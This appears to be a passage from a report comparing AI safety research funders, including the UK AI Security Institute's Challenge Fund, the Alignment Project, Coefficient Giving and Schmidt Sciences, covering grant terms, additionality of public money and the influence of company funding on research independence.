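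Resolution took six weeks to go from a first conversation to a confirmed grant. An applicant for £50,000 could wait ten weeks under the Challenge Fund's revised timetable.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder made over 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, spending $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. The Resolution grant, if paid in full, would exceed the 2025 total.

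Part of the rise came from an open call in early 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research. Coefficient expected to spend about $40 million on 21 research areas and asked applicants for only 300 words at the first stage. A separate *Request for Proposals* covered AI governance, including technical governance, until January 2026. Coefficient has since moved staff from that call to looking for neglected problems itself.

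Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also favours large projects. In the call it closed in May 2026, it offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, and was most interested in the larger tier. It preferred collaborations between several laboratories. According to Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), it pays year by year and may stop if a project makes too little progress. A foreign recipient must also show that it is equivalent to a US public charity.

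The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes smaller grants. It pools money from several donors and began in September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, a profile of its manager. *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, a page on the charitable funding website Manifund, lists more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants. Of these grants, 46 went through Manifund and averaged about $100,000. The fund promises to be fast but doesn't give a response time. *Find funding fast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends it for being quick.

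For individuals, the nearest equivalent is the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, launched it in summer 2026. It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund and aims to accept applications all year. Most grants will be below $150,000. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for six grants of $150,000 without raising more.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, with several philanthropists in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, now manages the fund, which has just over $10 million according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals that the fund had invited about a year earlier.

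Governance research has separate sources of money. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. One suggestion was that these countries could verify agreements as neutral parties.

In the table, a dash marks terms that the funder does not appear to have published.

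| Programme | Size | Typical grant | Who may apply | Speed | Payment | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund (closed) | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities, non-profits | Decision within 10 weeks | Monthly in arrears | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience |
| Systemic Safety Grants (closed) | Up to £4m | Up to £200,000 | Universities, businesses, non-profits | — | — | Risks to institutions and infrastructure |
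| Alignment Project (closed) | £27m | £50,000 to £1m | Universities, companies, non-profits, independent researchers | Awards under 7 months after opening | Monthly in arrears | Alignment, control |
| Coefficient technical call (closed) | About $40m | $50,000 to $5m | Researchers and organisations, including new ones | First reply in 2 weeks, decision about 2 months after full proposal | After legal checks | 21 areas of technical safety |
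| Coefficient governance call (closed) | No fixed total | $200,000 to $2m a year | Anyone | Reply within 3 weeks at each of two stages, then an investigation | — | Policy, law, technical governance |
| Schmidt Sciences 2026 call (closed) | — | Up to $1m, or $1m to $5m+ | Universities, research institutes, non-profits | Summer decision after May deadline | Yearly, if progress is good | Misalignment, evaluation, oversight |
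| Tactical Opportunities Fund | Over $30m raised | About $100,000 through Manifund | — | Fast, no stated time | — | Governance, alignment, evaluation |
| Transformative AI Fund (open) | About $1m to start | Under $150,000 | Individuals, organisations | No stated time yet | — | Technical safety, governance |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | About $450,000 in the latest round | Universities, non-profits, companies | About a year from call to announcement | — | Evaluation, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents |
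| Astralis and Macroscopic call (closed) | About $10m | $100,000 to $2m | Researchers, writers, builders, conveners | Decision within 8 weeks | — | Middle powers and AI |

### Which funder suits which applicant

The Challenge Fund was best suited to a university group that needed £150,000 for a year of experiments. The university could wait for its money, and AISI paid more towards overheads than Schmidt does. On a budget of £90,000 for staff and £12,000 for other direct costs, AISI's flat rate for overheads came to £18,000. Schmidt caps overheads at 10%, which would be £10,200 if the cap applies to all direct costs, and the university would have to cover the difference. Schmidt is still the better choice for three laboratories planning a three-year project, which would have been far too big for the Challenge Fund.

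A small non-profit would probably do better with the Tactical Opportunities Fund, whose average grant through Manifund is about the size of a smaller Challenge Fund award. The Challenge Fund paid in arrears, which made it harder for such a group to use. Coefficient's governance call also offered established organisations unrestricted grants, which could cover rent or a new hire and weren't tied to one project, but it held applications for them to a higher standard.

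Independent researchers needed a host to get money from the Challenge Fund, and usually needed one for the Alignment Project too. The Transformative AI Fund accepts individuals directly. It also suits smaller requests. Its predecessor made over 820 grants averaging about $42,000, for a total of just under $35 million, while the Challenge Fund's minimum was about $67,000. Coefficient would consider independent researchers for governance work but generally preferred people working with an institution.

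A policy team would have struggled to fit the Challenge Fund's technical priorities. The Astralis call suited policy research, such as a study of how Britain and Japan might help verify a US-China agreement. That call closed on 23 October 2026, and the last applicants may not hear back until 18 December. A team starting now could ask the Transformative AI Fund to pay for a small pilot.

If the team wanted to train people instead, it could apply to Coefficient's programme for building up the field. The University of California, Santa Cruz's listing, *Coefficient Giving*, describes the programme as open until further notice, with grants averaging around $300,000 and most decisions within three months.

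### What a government funder adds

AISI could offer grantees help from its researchers and, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, a chance to influence model tests and policy. Few private funders could promise that. AISI tests the most powerful models before release, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted.

Some evidence suggests that the route works. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) describes many cases in which technical research informed important policy choices. In Irving's first few days at AISI, officials asked for help getting the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. However, Irving is sympathetic to AISI and remains an adviser to it, and the examples concern people who worked there. An outside grantee would have had to rely on a Research Sponsor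 to bring a finding to the right official.

However, applicants had to accept payment in arrears, and those applying to the Challenge Fund needed an eligible host. They also faced changes of plan, such as the fund's earlier deadline and the second Alignment Project round that never opened. Private funders change their plans too. Coefficient had hoped to keep its governance call open indefinitely. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after nine years, and the Meridian Institute, which originally ran the AI Safety Fund, announced its own closure in June 2025.

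AISI at least has a multi-year budget. *UK government confirms £55 billion boost for science and tech R&D* (Shead, 2025) reported an allocation of £240 million for a period ending in 2029/30, before the October increase. Outside researchers can't assume much of this money will reach them, since the whole Challenge Fund equalled about 2% of it.

### Does public money add to philanthropic money?

Public grants could replace private ones. When the Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, Coefficient's technical call was open for another six weeks and covered several of the same subjects, including removing dangerous knowledge from models and testing debate as a method of oversight. A strong team could have applied to both. If AISI paid for a project that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, the grant mainly freed Coefficient's money for other uses. AISI's additionality rule was meant to prevent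 this, but such rules are hard to enforce.

The totals show no sign that philanthropists withdrew. Coefficient's technical spending more than tripled in the year that the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project opened. It might have grown even faster without them, but Coefficient's chief executive said it grew because better models had made experiments more useful and because money and talent had become the main shortages.

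The relative size of the UK's public funding in 2025 depends on which spending is counted. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that sum, about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent on alignment and oversight in 2024. By that measure, the UK had outspent the field's largest philanthropist. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is $46 million, which appears to include more kinds of technical safety work and would make the UK's contribution less than half of Coefficient's. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, also pointed to a £59 million programme at ARIA, another British public agency, so public money was already substantial before the Alignment Project.

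Some of the Alignment Project's £27 million came from private sources, including Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which might otherwise have given the same money directly to researchers. AISI has published OpenAI's share but no full breakdown, so the public cannot tell how much of the total was new funding.

The case for public money is stronger for societal resilience than for alignment. Coefficient's governance call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, so a proposal to train union members or study AI in courtrooms would probably have failed. A hospital regulator needs such research even if no catastrophe happens. In alignment, government grants are becoming easier to replace with donations. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and expects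 organisations to become scarcer than money.

Private money may also draw people away from public bodies. Resolution acknowledged that it might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing with other groups for the same people, and AISI's alignment team is an early example. A larger grant budget would not make up for losing the staff who choose and supervise the projects.

### Company money and independence

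The Challenge Fund had no announced company backers, but the Alignment Project has several. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also in the coalition. AISI therefore takes money for research from companies whose models it tests. The project's advisory board includes Sydney Levine, who works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

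A company could influence research without vetoing any proposals, because researchers who hope for another grant or depend on its computing credits may avoid questions that could embarrass it. A small contribution may also earn the company a reputation for supporting safety. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million "a rounding error" compared with the trillions going into AI development.

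OpenAI addressed the first concern in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, writing that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could get funding. It also argued that outside teams should test ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. The timing supports OpenAI's account of the first round, because AISI had chosen the topics and collected the applications before OpenAI joined. Any later round would begin with OpenAI already in the coalition, which Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had belonged to from the start.

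The UK government argues that pooling brings in resources that a research grant alone cannot. At the launch in July 2025, it invited partners to contribute computing power and venture capital as well as grants, so that safety research could keep up with AI's capabilities. Other funders have formed similar pools. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists a 2026 call for research on interacting AI agents from Schmidt, Google DeepMind, Google.org, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million.

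Resolution's founders took company money for the Alignment Project but decided against working inside a company. They argued that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that outsiders can speak more loudly if alignment proves harder than expected. These decisions are compatible because a company gets much less control from funding a grant that a public body awards than from employing the researchers. But Resolution still needs companies to give it access to their best models. It also began with a single funder, and it expects future philanthropy to come partly from the OpenAI Foundation and from wealth created by Anthropic's stock market listing. Because that money would come from the same companies, avoiding corporate grants would not remove the industry's influence.

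Gifts of computing make researchers more directly dependent on the donor. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of model credits to a new UK biosecurity initiative in October 2026. That is more than the £165 million the government set aside for the initiative's laboratory and for countermeasures against pathogens. Unlike cash, credits tie a project to the donor's models, so researchers who wanted to compare those models with a competitor's would need money from somewhere else.
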